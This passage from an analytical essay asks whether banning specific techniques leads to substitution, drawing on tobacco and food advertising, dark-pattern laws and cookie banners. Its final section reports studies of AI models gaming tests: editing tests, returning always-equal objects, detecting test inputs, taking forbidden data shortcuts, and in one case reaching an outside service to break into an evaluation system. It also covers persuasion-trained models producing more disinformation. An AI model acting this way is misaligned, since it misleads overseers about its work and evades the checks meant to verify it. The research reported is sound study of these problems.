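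The timing fits substitution, and an association of in-store marketers had predicted that the ban would bring its members millions of dollars. But there was no comparison group of shops unaffected by the ban, and the discounts could have been a response to the higher prices. The share of the industry's marketing spending that went to shops had also already risen from 33% in 1987 to 48% in 1997, so the ban probably accelerated a shift that was already under way.

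Meanwhile cigarette sales fell. Manufacturers shipped 10.3% fewer cigarettes in 1999 than in 1998, though part of that may reflect changes in wholesalers' stocks. The US Department of Agriculture's estimate of cigarettes sold to consumers fell by 6.5%. Higher prices are the obvious explanation. By 2022 the FTC counted 173.5 billion cigarettes sold, less than half the 1999 figure. The companies still spent $8.01 billion on marketing that year, 85.9% of it on price discounts. Companies can keep replacing the marketing channels they lose while the harm falls for other reasons.

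### Whether wider tobacco bans work better

If companies move to whatever channels remain open, a ban that closes most channels should work better than one that closes one or two. *Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) compared 22 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich states, over two decades, allowing for differences in tobacco prices, incomes and unemployment. A comprehensive set of bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set had little or no effect. Saffer and Chaloupka also expected the removal of American billboards to have little effect.

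Saffer (2003), in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*, explained why partial advertising bans can fail. Each extra dollar of advertising raises sales by less than the one before. When a ban closes some media, the company moves to others that work less well, so the same budget sells less. The company may then spend more to make up the difference. On this account, a partial ban can fail even when the remaining media are distinctly less effective than the banned ones.

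Another possible explanation for the weak effect of partial bans follows from the same reasoning. Saffer thought that national tobacco advertising might already be so heavy that more of it would sell almost no extra cigarettes. If so, a partial ban may fail only because it was mistargeted, and spending figures like the American ones are needed to show that advertisers moved their money to other media.

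A later study by Saffer covered 102 countries and reached the same conclusion. According to the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the study found that consumption per person fell about 8% in countries with complete bans and 1% in countries without them. Saffer had no consistent price or income data for so many countries, so tobacco tax increases by richer governments at the same time could explain some of the gap. A rapid review in *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries* estimated that a partial ban could reduce the share of people who smoke by 1% and a comprehensive ban by 9%.

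Other researchers are less sure that even comprehensive bans reduce smoking much. *Youth smoking prevalence in developed and developing countries* lists four earlier comparisons of adult smoking across countries. Two of them, including Saffer and Chaloupka's, found modest effects from comprehensive bans, and the other two found none. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* covers four reviews of advertising bans, none of which found a clear reduction in smoking.

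The newest pooled analysis is more favourable to bans. According to its publisher, BMJ Group, it appeared in *Tobacco Control* in January 2025 and combined 16 studies with about half a million participants. Bans were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting, but there was no link with quitting. Most of the studies looked only at partial bans, so the results count against the view that partial bans are useless. However, most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group, and the researchers rated the risk of bias as moderate or high.

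Governments that restrict tobacco advertising tend to adopt other anti-smoking policies too, and those may account for much of any fall in smoking. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covered 476 studies of tobacco policy. Bans on smoking in public places lowered the odds that people smoked by 19%, anti-smoking campaigns by 15% and tax increases by 12%. Researchers who compare smoking before and after an advertising ban can easily attribute one of these effects to the ban.

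Substitution by tobacco companies seems well established, comprehensive bans probably reduce smoking by a few per cent, and it is still unclear whether substitution cancels out a partial ban. These findings weaken the strong claim against lists, because a comprehensive ban is still a list of banned media, though a much longer one. If it cuts consumption by 6%, listing has affected some of the world's most experienced advertisers.

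A tobacco advertising ban need not rely on its list alone, however. The 2003 international tobacco control treaty defines advertising to include any commercial communication with the "aim, effect or likely effect" of promoting tobacco, so a company cannot escape a ban that follows this wording just by inventing a new medium. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* quotes the treaty's guidelines, which describe a ban as "effective only if it has a broad scope". A broad ban is simpler for tobacco than for manipulation, because a government can try to stop all promotion of cigarettes without losing much of value, whereas nobody wants to stop all persuasion.

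### British food advertising since January 2026

Britain is now trying a narrower ban on advertising food high in fat, salt or sugar. It took effect on 5 January 2026, according to *UK LHF advertising restrictions in force* (2026), a note by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Companies may no longer advertise "identifiable" less healthy products on television or on-demand services between 5:30am and 9pm, or in paid online media at any hour. *ASA issues final guidance on less healthy food advertising restrictions* (2025), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, sets out what remains lawful. The rules do not cover radio, press and posters, or small and medium-sized companies. They also exempt brand advertisements, which promote a company or a range without showing an identifiable less healthy product.

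The government wrote that exemption on purpose. According to Taylor Wessing's *HFSS promotion placement and advertising* (2025), the restrictions were originally due to begin in January 2023, and the final delay, from October 2025 to January 2026, was partly to clarify the exemption. Food Manufacture's *Brand exemptions defined, as Government clears up junk food ad rules* (2025) reports that people had worried about loopholes for advertising that does not explicitly mention a product. A chocolate maker that switches to brand advertising is therefore doing what the government meant to allow. The switch counts as circumvention only if the brand advertisement sells as much chocolate to children as the old one did.

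Osborne Clarke explained that an advertisement loses the exemption if it features a character linked to a specific less healthy product, but may feature one that stands only for a company or a whole range. The Advertising Standards Authority has already enforced this distinction. West (2026), in *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley’s under new HFSS rules*, reported six rulings in July. *M&M’s character infringes UK food advert rules* (Bhowmik, 2026) described one of them, which banned an advertisement because of its M&M's character. Mars broke the rules again in December, according to Bhowmik's *Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules* (2026). These breaches suggest that the rules constrain even a company with ready access to legal advice.

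Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026) reports that XR, an advertising technology company, found far fewer identifiable products classed as less healthy in this year's Christmas campaigns, and more celebrities. Advanced Television's *HFSS restrictions hit short-term sales potential* (2026) reports predictions by System1, a firm that tests advertisements. Its predicted short-term sales from advertisements in the affected food categories had fallen by an average of 8.3% since 2025, while its measure of long-term brand building was broadly unchanged. Andrew Tindall, an executive at System1, said that advertisers had the same objective as before but had lost close-up shots of food, price offers and direct calls to buy, and that the best of them had turned to entertainment.

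This is close to what the toy model would predict for evenly matched techniques, where a persuader that loses its best methods keeps most of its strength. However, the 8.3% is a testing firm's score for the advertisements themselves, and doesn't measure changes in sales or how many children see them. Many companies had voluntarily followed the rules from October 2025, so part of the comparison year was already affected.

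Other evidence from 2026 shows only that companies advertise in ways the rules don't list. *Junk food chains getting around advert rules by using social media* (Retail Gazette, 2026) reports that the charity Bite Back accused the largest fast food chains of getting around the rules by promoting food to young people on social media. The law covers paid online advertising but not companies' posts on their own accounts. Companies posted there before the ban too, so showing that they replaced paid adverts with these posts would require evidence that they now post more.

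The list of restricted products also has a gap, because it relies on a scoring system from 2004/05 to define less healthy foods. The government published an updated version in January 2026 but has not yet applied it to advertising. Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) examined the advertisements shown during the final of *Britain's Got Talent*, a popular family programme. Seven identifiable products, including burgers and crisps, passed the old system, and six of them would probably fail the new one. The sample covered only one evening of television, and the Alliance campaigns for tighter rules. The advertisements may be lawful only because the definition is old, and not because any advertiser adapted to it.

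Comparing spending by medium before and after January 2026 would show whether advertisers moved money to posters, radio and brand campaigns. The analyses from XR and System1 do not measure that, and it is too early to know whether children eat less of these foods. The government expected the ban to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets. For around 14 million children, that is up to roughly 500 calories each per year, or less than two a day. An effect that small will be hard to detect even if advertisers do not find ways to offset it.

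The British rules will also reveal little about whether more capable persuaders adapt better. Small companies, which would make the natural comparison, are exempt.

### Infant formula and toddler milk

The rules on infant formula have a similar boundary problem, and it took decades to address. In 1981 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes, after campaigners blamed the promotion of formula in poor countries for illness and death among babies. The code calls for an end to public advertising of any product presented as a partial or total replacement for breast milk. It is not legally binding, so each country decides what to put into its own law. Britain, for example, bans advertising infant formula to the public but allows ads for follow-on formula, which is for babies over six months.

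Manufacturers also sell toddler milks, sometimes called growing-up milks, for children over one. These often have the same brand name, colours and mascot as the company's infant formula, with a different number on the tin. An advertisement for the toddler milk can therefore remind parents of the infant formula, just as a chocolate maker's brand advertisement can remind them of a particular bar. Companies could argue that toddler milk did not replace breast milk, so the code did not cover it.

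The United States gives reason for caution about treating toddler milk as an invention for evading the code. It voted against the code in 1981 and never made it law, yet companies promote toddler milk there too. They have an ordinary commercial motive, since a family that moves on to toddler milk remains a customer for longer. So toddler milk advertisements in countries with a ban don't prove that companies substituted them for infant formula advertisements. Proof would require evidence that promotion of toddler milk grew faster where the law had banned promotion of infant formula, and that it led parents to buy infant formula.

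Breastfeeding rates also do not show whether the code reduced harm overall, because maternity leave, hospital practice and women's employment affect them too. WHO did not state until 2016, 35 years after the code, that milks marketed for children up to the age of three count as breast-milk substitutes. The same guidance advised against packaging that uses one product to promote another. Governments still had to change their own laws to match.

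## What happened when laws named specific dark patterns?

The tobacco and food rules mostly list media and products. Regulators in California, India and Europe have gone further and banned specific interface designs, so researchers can visit websites and count which remain. They have mostly found plain non-compliance. There is much less evidence that firms replaced banned designs with permitted ones.

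### California's opt-out rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to stop a business from selling or sharing their personal information, usually through an opt-out link on its homepage. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 made it the first American law to ban dark patterns explicitly. The statute defines them by their effect on autonomy, as Strahilevitz pointed out, but the regulations also prohibit specific practices. A business must not make people verify their identity to opt out, make opting out harder than opting in, or offer a cookie-settings tool as the only way to opt out. The regulations also set broader principles, such as requiring the process to be easy to understand and take "minimal steps".

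In *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024), Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, including Strahilevitz, tested how websites behaved under these rules. The team, led from the University of Chicago, chose 330 popular commercial sites that had an opt-out link and were large enough for the law to apply. In March 2024 one researcher, using a Californian internet connection and an invented identity, tried to opt out on all of them. Software took a screenshot at every click. A second researcher independently labelled the designs using the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The team also read the sites' emails for two months, because some obstacles appear only after a person submits the request.

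The researcher could not submit a request on 37 sites, usually because the page was broken, gave vague instructions, or told her to phone or send an email. Requests to another 48 sites were still incomplete, or their status was unknown, two months later. The remaining 245 sites (74%) counted as resolved, although 51 of them replied that they could find no such customer.

Tran and colleagues then classified the designs on 292 sites, leaving out the 37 where the request had failed and one that said it sold no data. They sorted each design by whether the regulations clearly prohibited it, might prohibit it, or did not cover it.

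| Status under the rules in 2024 | Design | Sites (of 292) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Identity confirmation by email or phone | 71 |
| Prohibited | Replies readable only after logging a code in a "privacy portal" | 41 |
| Prohibited | More steps to opt out than to opt in | 24 |
| Prohibited | Diversion to cookie settings | 21 |
| Prohibited | Separate requests for sale and sharing, or for each service | 17 |
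| Uncertain | Nine or more clicks to opt out | 56 |
| Uncertain | Long, confusing disclosure page | 41 |
| Uncertain | Opt-out control that is hard to see | 27 |
| Uncertain | Confusing choices, such as double negatives | 19 |
| Uncertain | Other follow-up tasks | 6 |
| Not covered | Unclear request receipt | 62 |
| Not covered | CAPTCHA test (a puzzle to prove one is human) | 8 |

Only 92 sites, or 31.5%, had none of these. Including the sites where the request could not be submitted would lower the share to about 28%.

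The most common design, identity confirmation, is evidence of non-compliance rather than circumvention, because it breaks the words of the rule. Businesses "shall not require a consumer to verify their identity" to opt out, but these 71 sites did, typically by emailing a link that the person had to click within a limited time.

Some site operators may not have chosen this design themselves. Among sites that used OneTrust, the largest supplier of opt-out software in the sample, 33% sent their replies through a portal that required verification. These were about 36 of the 41 sites with this design, so a single product may account for most of these violations. If so, a regulator could fix dozens of sites at once by persuading OneTrust to change its software.

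In the uncertain cases, the regulations use words such as "minimal steps" and "necessary" without setting a threshold. Tran and colleagues had to set their own, and treated nine clicks as too many because that was one standard deviation above the average. The labellers also found these designs hard to recognize. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.18 on confusing choices and 0.36 on overlong disclosures, but 0.93 on whether opting out took more steps than opting in. Vague wording is therefore harder to enforce, even though it is harder to evade. The enforcement staff Rossi and Parkin interviewed said they needed solid evidence that a design broke a legal provision, and that matching a researcher's catalogue of dark patterns was not enough.

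The unclear request receipt is a more plausible example of circumvention. On 62 sites, people who opted out received no notification, or one so vague that they could not tell whether they had succeeded. The regulations in force at the time said that a business "may" provide a way to confirm that it had processed a request. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan, 2023) found that the first draft of these regulations said businesses "should" display whether they had processed an opt-out signal sent by a browser, but the final version said "may".

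Tran and colleagues suspect that interface designers were exploiting this gap. They may be right, but a site may also fail to send a confirmation because nobody built one. No earlier count exists to show that missing confirmations became more common after other obstacles became illegal. Tran and colleagues also say that the general ban on confusing elements presumably covers unclear receipts, which seems inconsistent with their own classification.

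California has now closed the gap. Since 1 January 2026, businesses have had to let people confirm the status of an opt-out request, according to *Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect*, a notice from the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy. The agency amended its rules less than two years after the researchers recorded the problem, which is quick for a regulator, but a web designer can change an interface much sooner.

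Tran and colleagues think that the opt-out process has improved since the 2023 amendments. They compare their results with a 2020 study by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, which asked more than 500 Californians to opt out and describe what happened. Only 40% of those requests were fully resolved, compared with 74% in 2024. More than 10% of the companies in the earlier study demanded things like government identity documents or selfies, but Tran and colleagues rarely encountered such demands.

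However, the Consumer Reports volunteers dealt with 216 data brokers, which make their living selling personal information. Tran and colleagues looked mainly at shops, banks, news sites and other consumer businesses, which presumably lose less when someone opts out. They also excluded sites without an opt-out link, which Consumer Reports found was missing from 11% of the brokers' homepages. The 74% also includes sites that found no matching customer. If only explicit confirmations count, the figure is 58%. Opting out may well have become easier, but these two studies cannot show by how much, or whether the ban on dark patterns caused it.

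### India's thirteen patterns

India relies more openly on a list. In November 2023 its Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines that name 13 dark patterns, including false urgency, basket sneaking (adding items to a customer's basket without asking), subscription traps and drip pricing (revealing charges only at the last step). Violations can bring a fine of up to two million rupees and six months in prison.

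Few platforms seem to have changed much at first. In June 2025 the authority told them to audit themselves and remove any dark patterns within three months. That November it announced that 26 large e-commerce companies had declared their platforms free of dark patterns, and it urged others to follow.

LocalCircles (2025), an Indian community platform and polling company, reported dark patterns on 21 of the same 26 companies' platforms. Eleven still used drip pricing, including Flipkart, MakeMyTrip and Zomato. LocalCircles thought many companies had signed their declarations without a thorough review and some did not understand what drip pricing was. It asked the authority for a standard declaration form and a check on what companies declare.

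LocalCircles relies on user complaints and on its own detection tool, whose results its staff check by hand. It had also lobbied the government to act against dark patterns. Its figures are not an official audit, and a company with a different definition of a hidden charge might dispute some of them. But even if the count of 21 out of 26 included a good many errors, the declarations would still look unreliable.

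The companies that signed looked better than the rest. Five of the 26 (19%) had no dark patterns, compared with about 3% of the roughly 300 platforms that LocalCircles studied. The self-audits may have helped, or companies with fewer dark patterns may have been more willing to sign.

These findings are again mostly about non-compliance, but LocalCircles would have had trouble detecting anything else. Its tool searches for the 13 patterns on the official list, so it would miss a firm that switched to an unlisted design. The one exception is "privacy zuckering", which means tricking people into sharing more personal data than they intended. LocalCircles counts it even though the guidelines do not name it.

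*Most online platforms in India refrain from resolving their dark patterns* (2025), published by LocalCircles in September, reported privacy zuckering, an unlisted pattern, on 30% of platforms. By November the figure was 22%, though it might have risen if platforms were moving from listed to unlisted designs. The two sets of platforms were not identical, and two months is a short time. But the listed patterns had hardly declined either. False urgency went from 13% to 11% and drip pricing from 69% to 66%, and a firm that keeps its hidden charges has no reason to look for a substitute.

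### Cookie banners in Europe

The best before-and-after evidence comes from cookie banners, which ask visitors to let a website store small files, called cookies, on their devices. Advertisers use some cookies to track people across sites. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, requires consent to be freely given but does not say how a banner should look. Courts and regulators later ruled out particular designs one at a time, which in practice created a growing list of prohibitions.

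In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* that a preselected option does not count as consent. At the end of 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for offering a button to accept cookies without an equally easy way to refuse them. A task force of European regulators issued common guidance in January 2023. National authorities did not always agree. Italy's guidance, for example, discouraged giving visitors an equal option to refuse on the first screen.

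Preselected options have nearly disappeared from cookie banners, apparently because they were banned. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, compared their December 2024 survey with earlier ones. Two studies with data from 2019 had found preselected options on 46.5% and 56.2% of banners. A 2022 study found them on 1.9%, and Grossman and colleagues found them on 1.3% of banners on European sites. The studies sampled different sites, but that could hardly explain a fall from about half to almost none.

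Reject buttons have spread more slowly. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used web archives to replay old versions of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites where they detected a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. Because these are the same sites at both dates, a change in the sample cannot explain the rise.

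The timing in France suggests that enforcement mattered more than publishing the rule. Dimova and colleagues saw compliance jump after the CNIL's decisions against Google and Meta. They saw no comparable jump after the CNIL issued its recommendation on cookies, or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. By March 2022, 16% more French sites had complied, and a further 22% had by September. One of the researchers works at the CNIL, which has an interest in this result, but a separate study by Berens and colleagues, cited by Grossman and colleagues, recorded a similar change in Germany. The share of banners with both buttons on the first screen rose from 15.3% to 47.8% between 2021 and 2022 on the same 389 sites.

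The current share of banners with both buttons is less certain than the direction of change. Grossman and colleagues inspected screenshots of live European sites by hand and found both buttons on 60.6% of banners in December 2024, twice the figure Dimova and colleagues reported for that September. Dimova and colleagues used software on archived pages, which detected only about half of the banners a person could find, and they describe their results as a lower bound. Even by the higher figure, about two in five banners lack an easy way to refuse.

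Sites that added a reject button could still steer people towards "accept". To measure this, Grossman and colleagues ran 894 compliant banners through a computer vision model that estimates how strongly each part of an image draws the eye. On 38% of them, the accept button was at least 7% more noticeable than the alternatives. Earlier researchers had checked only for a highlighted button, which would have identified 27% of the banners. The difference came from subtler choices, such as the buttons' position and size, and whether "reject" was a plain text link. European sites were about 48% more likely than others to use such designs, which Grossman and colleagues interpret as an innovative response to regulation.

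That fits substitution, but highlighting is older than the French decisions. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the top 500 German websites, apparently one that Krisam and colleagues published in 2021, in which 86% of banners with a reject option used visual nudging. So designers did not invent the technique to get around the CNIL, but they may have come to depend on it more, since they have little reason to make "accept" stand out on a banner with no reject button. Confirming this would require checking whether individual sites added highlighting when they added the button.

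Cookie paywalls, which let visitors refuse tracking only if they pay, look more like a response to the rules. The first study found them on 0.7% of 2,800 sites in 2022. Grossman and colleagues found them on 6.3% of European sites in 2024 and on none elsewhere. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) reports payment requests in 72 of 838 banners on European sites, or about 9%, in a 2025 crawl. One German magazine's site charged €4 to opt out. Most national regulators accept paywalls if the price is fair, so a site can obey the rule and still have nearly everyone accept tracking. However, the three studies used different samples, and none checked whether the sites with paywalls were those where a reject button had reduced consent. A publisher might also introduce a paywall just to gain subscribers.

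Singh and colleagues go further, concluding on weak evidence that dark patterns in banners became subtler as regulation tightened. Their software found no highlighted accept buttons on 1,960 banners, which is hard to believe given what Grossman and colleagues saw a few months earlier. It also found no banner that hid refusal on a second screen, yet it counted more clicks to refuse than to accept on 61% of European banners. Several of the supposedly new patterns are ordinary violations, such as placing third-party cookies before the visitor makes a choice, which happened on 44% of the European sites with banners. The only direct before-and-after comparison is four pairs of screenshots.

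By contrast, Dimova and colleagues report that an older study of 911 news and media sites in Europe and the United States found that reject options became more common after the GDPR, while nudging declined. Its data came from 2018 and 2019, before regulators had penalised anyone over a banner, so it provides little evidence of what sites did once regulators increased the pressure.

### Sorting the failures and testing for substitution

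Non-compliance explains more of these findings than either vague wording or gaps in the rules. The Californian table has 393 cases, counting each design on each site separately. Of these, 174 break a specific prohibition, 149 fall under vague wording, and only 70 are outside the rules altogether. India's hidden charges and Europe's missing reject buttons also break existing rules.

Paywalls are the most plausible case of circumvention, followed by eye-catching accept buttons and California's unclear receipts. In each case, a permitted design serves the same purpose as a forbidden one, but nobody has shown that firms adopted it because the other was banned.

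Mistargeting is harder to assess, because these studies count designs, not people's choices. Charatan mentions an earlier experiment in which 1.4% of visitors opted out when given a link at the foot of the page, the most common design in California, compared with 12.2% when given a visible banner. If so few people reach the opt-out form, removing an identity check from it will protect few visitors. California's rules may therefore target the wrong part of the process, even where businesses obey them.

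To prove substitution, a study would have to observe the same sites before and after a ban and count unlisted designs as well as listed ones. It should start before firms have had time to prepare, and include similar sites that the ban does not affect, since web design changes for other reasons too. The key evidence would be that sites that dropped a forbidden design adopted unlisted ones more often than sites that had never used it. To show that the new design had the same effect, researchers would need to know how many visitors refused at each stage.

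Charatan crawled the same 25,000 sites 13 times, starting two months before California's amendments took effect. Of the sites that had an opt-out link before the amendments, 24% later offered no way to opt out, which Charatan attributes to a change that exempted smaller businesses. That is a clear response to a change in the law, but the crawler looked for links and browser signals, so it would not have detected a new dark pattern. Berens and colleagues recorded both whether accept buttons stood out and whether visitors could easily refuse, but all their sites were German, so they had no comparison group that was not subject to European rules.

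No list of unlisted designs can be complete, so researchers also need to keep full recordings that they can search later for designs that had no name at the time. Tran and colleagues have such recordings, with a screenshot for every click, and California's rule change of January 2026 makes a test possible. Someone could check which of the 62 sites that gave unclear receipts now confirm requests properly. If those sites have since added CAPTCHAs or other permitted obstacles more often than the remaining 230, that would be good evidence of substitution.

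## What do AI systems do when a particular shortcut is forbidden?

AI systems allow a cleaner test of substitution than online shops do. Researchers can give an AI system the same task with and without a rule against a shortcut, but they can't rerun a website's history without the ban. Most of the experiments involve programming rather than persuasion, because a computer can check whether a program works.

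Researchers call the underlying behaviour specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined it as satisfying the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their early examples, a person judged whether a robot hand had grasped a ball. According to *What is specification gaming?*, the system fooled the judge by putting the hand between the ball and the camera. The example is old, and the system was far simpler than today's language models. A list of forbidden moves would have prevented the trick only if someone had thought of it in advance.

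Developers can forbid a language model from using a shortcut in several ways. They can put an instruction in the prompt, the text the model receives with its task. This leaves the model itself unchanged. They can penalize the shortcut in training, which makes the model less likely to use it. Or they can filter the outputs, which blocks the forbidden behaviour when the filter recognizes it but doesn't stop the model from producing it. An instruction is the closest of these to a legal ban, because a model can process the rule and still break it.

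### Instructions not to cheat

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave eight models programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Tests check code by comparing its output with the expected answer. The researchers altered them to contradict the written description of the task and told the models to follow the description, so any model that passed had cheated. Some tasks asked for a single function, and others for repairs to realistic software projects with many files.

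Every prompt compared on the single-function tasks told models not to modify the tests. With a loose prompt that said little else, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the unsolvable tasks. The strictest prompt also told models not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1%, with no significant loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks. The ban on modifying tests had left room for plenty of cheating, and nearly all of it disappeared when the prompt stated more fully what the user wanted and let the model stop and explain.

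On the software projects, a similar change of wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. In another version of these tasks, where the researchers had changed just one expected answer, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time even with the strict prompt.

Later studies used newer models and other shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, on data-analysis problems with a shortcut they were free to ignore. In one problem, the agent had to predict a number for each record, and records from the same user or device appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could score well by averaging the known answers for that user, but this method would fail on new users. In half of the runs, the prompt warned against this shortcut and others like it.

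In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) used nine programming problems with faulty checks, some of which rejected valid answers. Gomez compared a one-line instruction not to cheat with a policy document that named two forbidden acts, editing the tests and hardcoding (writing an expected answer into the program instead of computing it). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview also covers impossible tasks, and *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, gives the rates with and without a prompt against cheating.

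| Study and task | Model | Cheating with a loose or no instruction | Cheating with a stricter or added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, single functions | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Same | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Same study, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
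| Same source, impossible screen-control tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Prasad and colleagues, data analysis | Seven agents together | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| Same | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Same | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Gomez, one-line instruction | Eight models together | 23.6% | 16.9% |
| Same study, policy document | Eight models together | 23.6% | 9.7% |

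Instructions usually reduce cheating, by anywhere from a few percentage points to almost all of it. The rate rose in two rows, however, and in Gomez's study Gemini 3.5 Flash also cheated more often with the policy document than without it. These increases may be due to chance, since the margins of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro overlap and Gomez ran each model only 45 times per condition. Gomez also left out six models that rarely cheated to begin with, so the average covers only models with a known cheating problem.

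Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining cheating. Prasad and colleagues used another model to read the runs that both of their automated judges had classed as cheating. Six of the seven agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method in at least 88% of those runs. The cheating rate was 56% whether or not agents were asked to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it.

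*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests AI models, described models that altered tests or scoring code. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs of one task, and reported that METR's own changes to the prompt had not really helped.

How often a model cheats also depends on its circumstances. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) borrows from criminology the idea of a guardian, someone whose presence deters an offence. A guardian cue reduced GPT-5.6's cheating rate from 97% to 75% but had no clear effect on a DeepSeek or a Qwen model. Repeated failure and criticism raised the three models' combined rate from 68% to 86%. The researchers designed most of these comparisons after seeing their main results, so the figures are only suggestive.

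### Disobedience or substitution

Much of this cheating broke an explicit rule. The rule in the data-analysis study named the planted shortcuts, and many agents took them anyway. Gomez's policy document named both editing tests and hardcoding, so every case counted under that policy was a violation. Hardcoding fell from 50 runs to 12, and test editing from 35 to 23. Because the policy forbade both, this was a weak test of whether models switch to a different shortcut when one is forbidden. Gomez also counted only those two acts as cheating, so the study would have missed a model that switched to an unlisted trick, just as LocalCircles' detection tool in India would have missed a shop using an unlisted dark pattern.

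Zhong and colleagues found that some models left the tests alone, as instructed, but cheated in the program itself. One method was to return a special object that counted as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeded. Another was to count how often the test had called the function and change the answer accordingly. A third was to recognize the exact test inputs and treat them differently. On one set of software projects, GPT-5 and o3 used each of these methods, and test editing, in more than 14% of their successful cheats. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs, so they mostly broke the rule instead of working around it.

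The researchers then made the tests read-only, which turned the rule into a technical barrier. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing tests, but models could still cheat in other ways. The moderate claim predicts this result, because losing one technique hurts a system most when it uses few others. Hiding the tests altogether reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on legitimate tasks.

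The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no clear trend in its tests of hacking skill, in which models must find a hidden string of characters while staying within a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model studied sometimes tried a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

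AISI concluded that training methods, and not just capability, substantially affect how much models cheat. This is consistent with the moderate claim, which concerns how well a system can replace a forbidden technique, not how often it tries, since a capable model may simply obey. But the models that did cheat often tried several methods, sometimes within one attempt. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the evaluation system.

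### Models trained to win sales, votes and attention

Programming tests have a correct answer, whereas a persuader succeeds by winning over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to do this in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 characters in the audience.

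For each product, the model wrote two pitches and the simulated customers chose between them. In the simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the pitch that the majority preferred and the reasoning that preceded it. In the other method, text feedback, it also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. El and Zou then compared the trained models head-to-head with their untrained versions on new material, where a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content.

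These are the results for text feedback:

| Market and harm | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, populist language | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.69% | 29.87% |
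| | Llama | 4.9 | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Harmful content increased in nine of these ten comparisons. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the trade-off look steeper by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase comes from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from training it with text feedback. That rise is relative, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

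The pitches that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation were too few to explain most of Llama's gain in sales. If that 2.60% of pitches had won every comparison, and the rest had done no better than the untrained model's, the win rate would have risen by 1.3 points instead of 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the improvement came from something else, and a perfectly enforced ban on misrepresentation would have left most of it in place. For Qwen, rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by 57% but the win rate by less than a tenth of a point.

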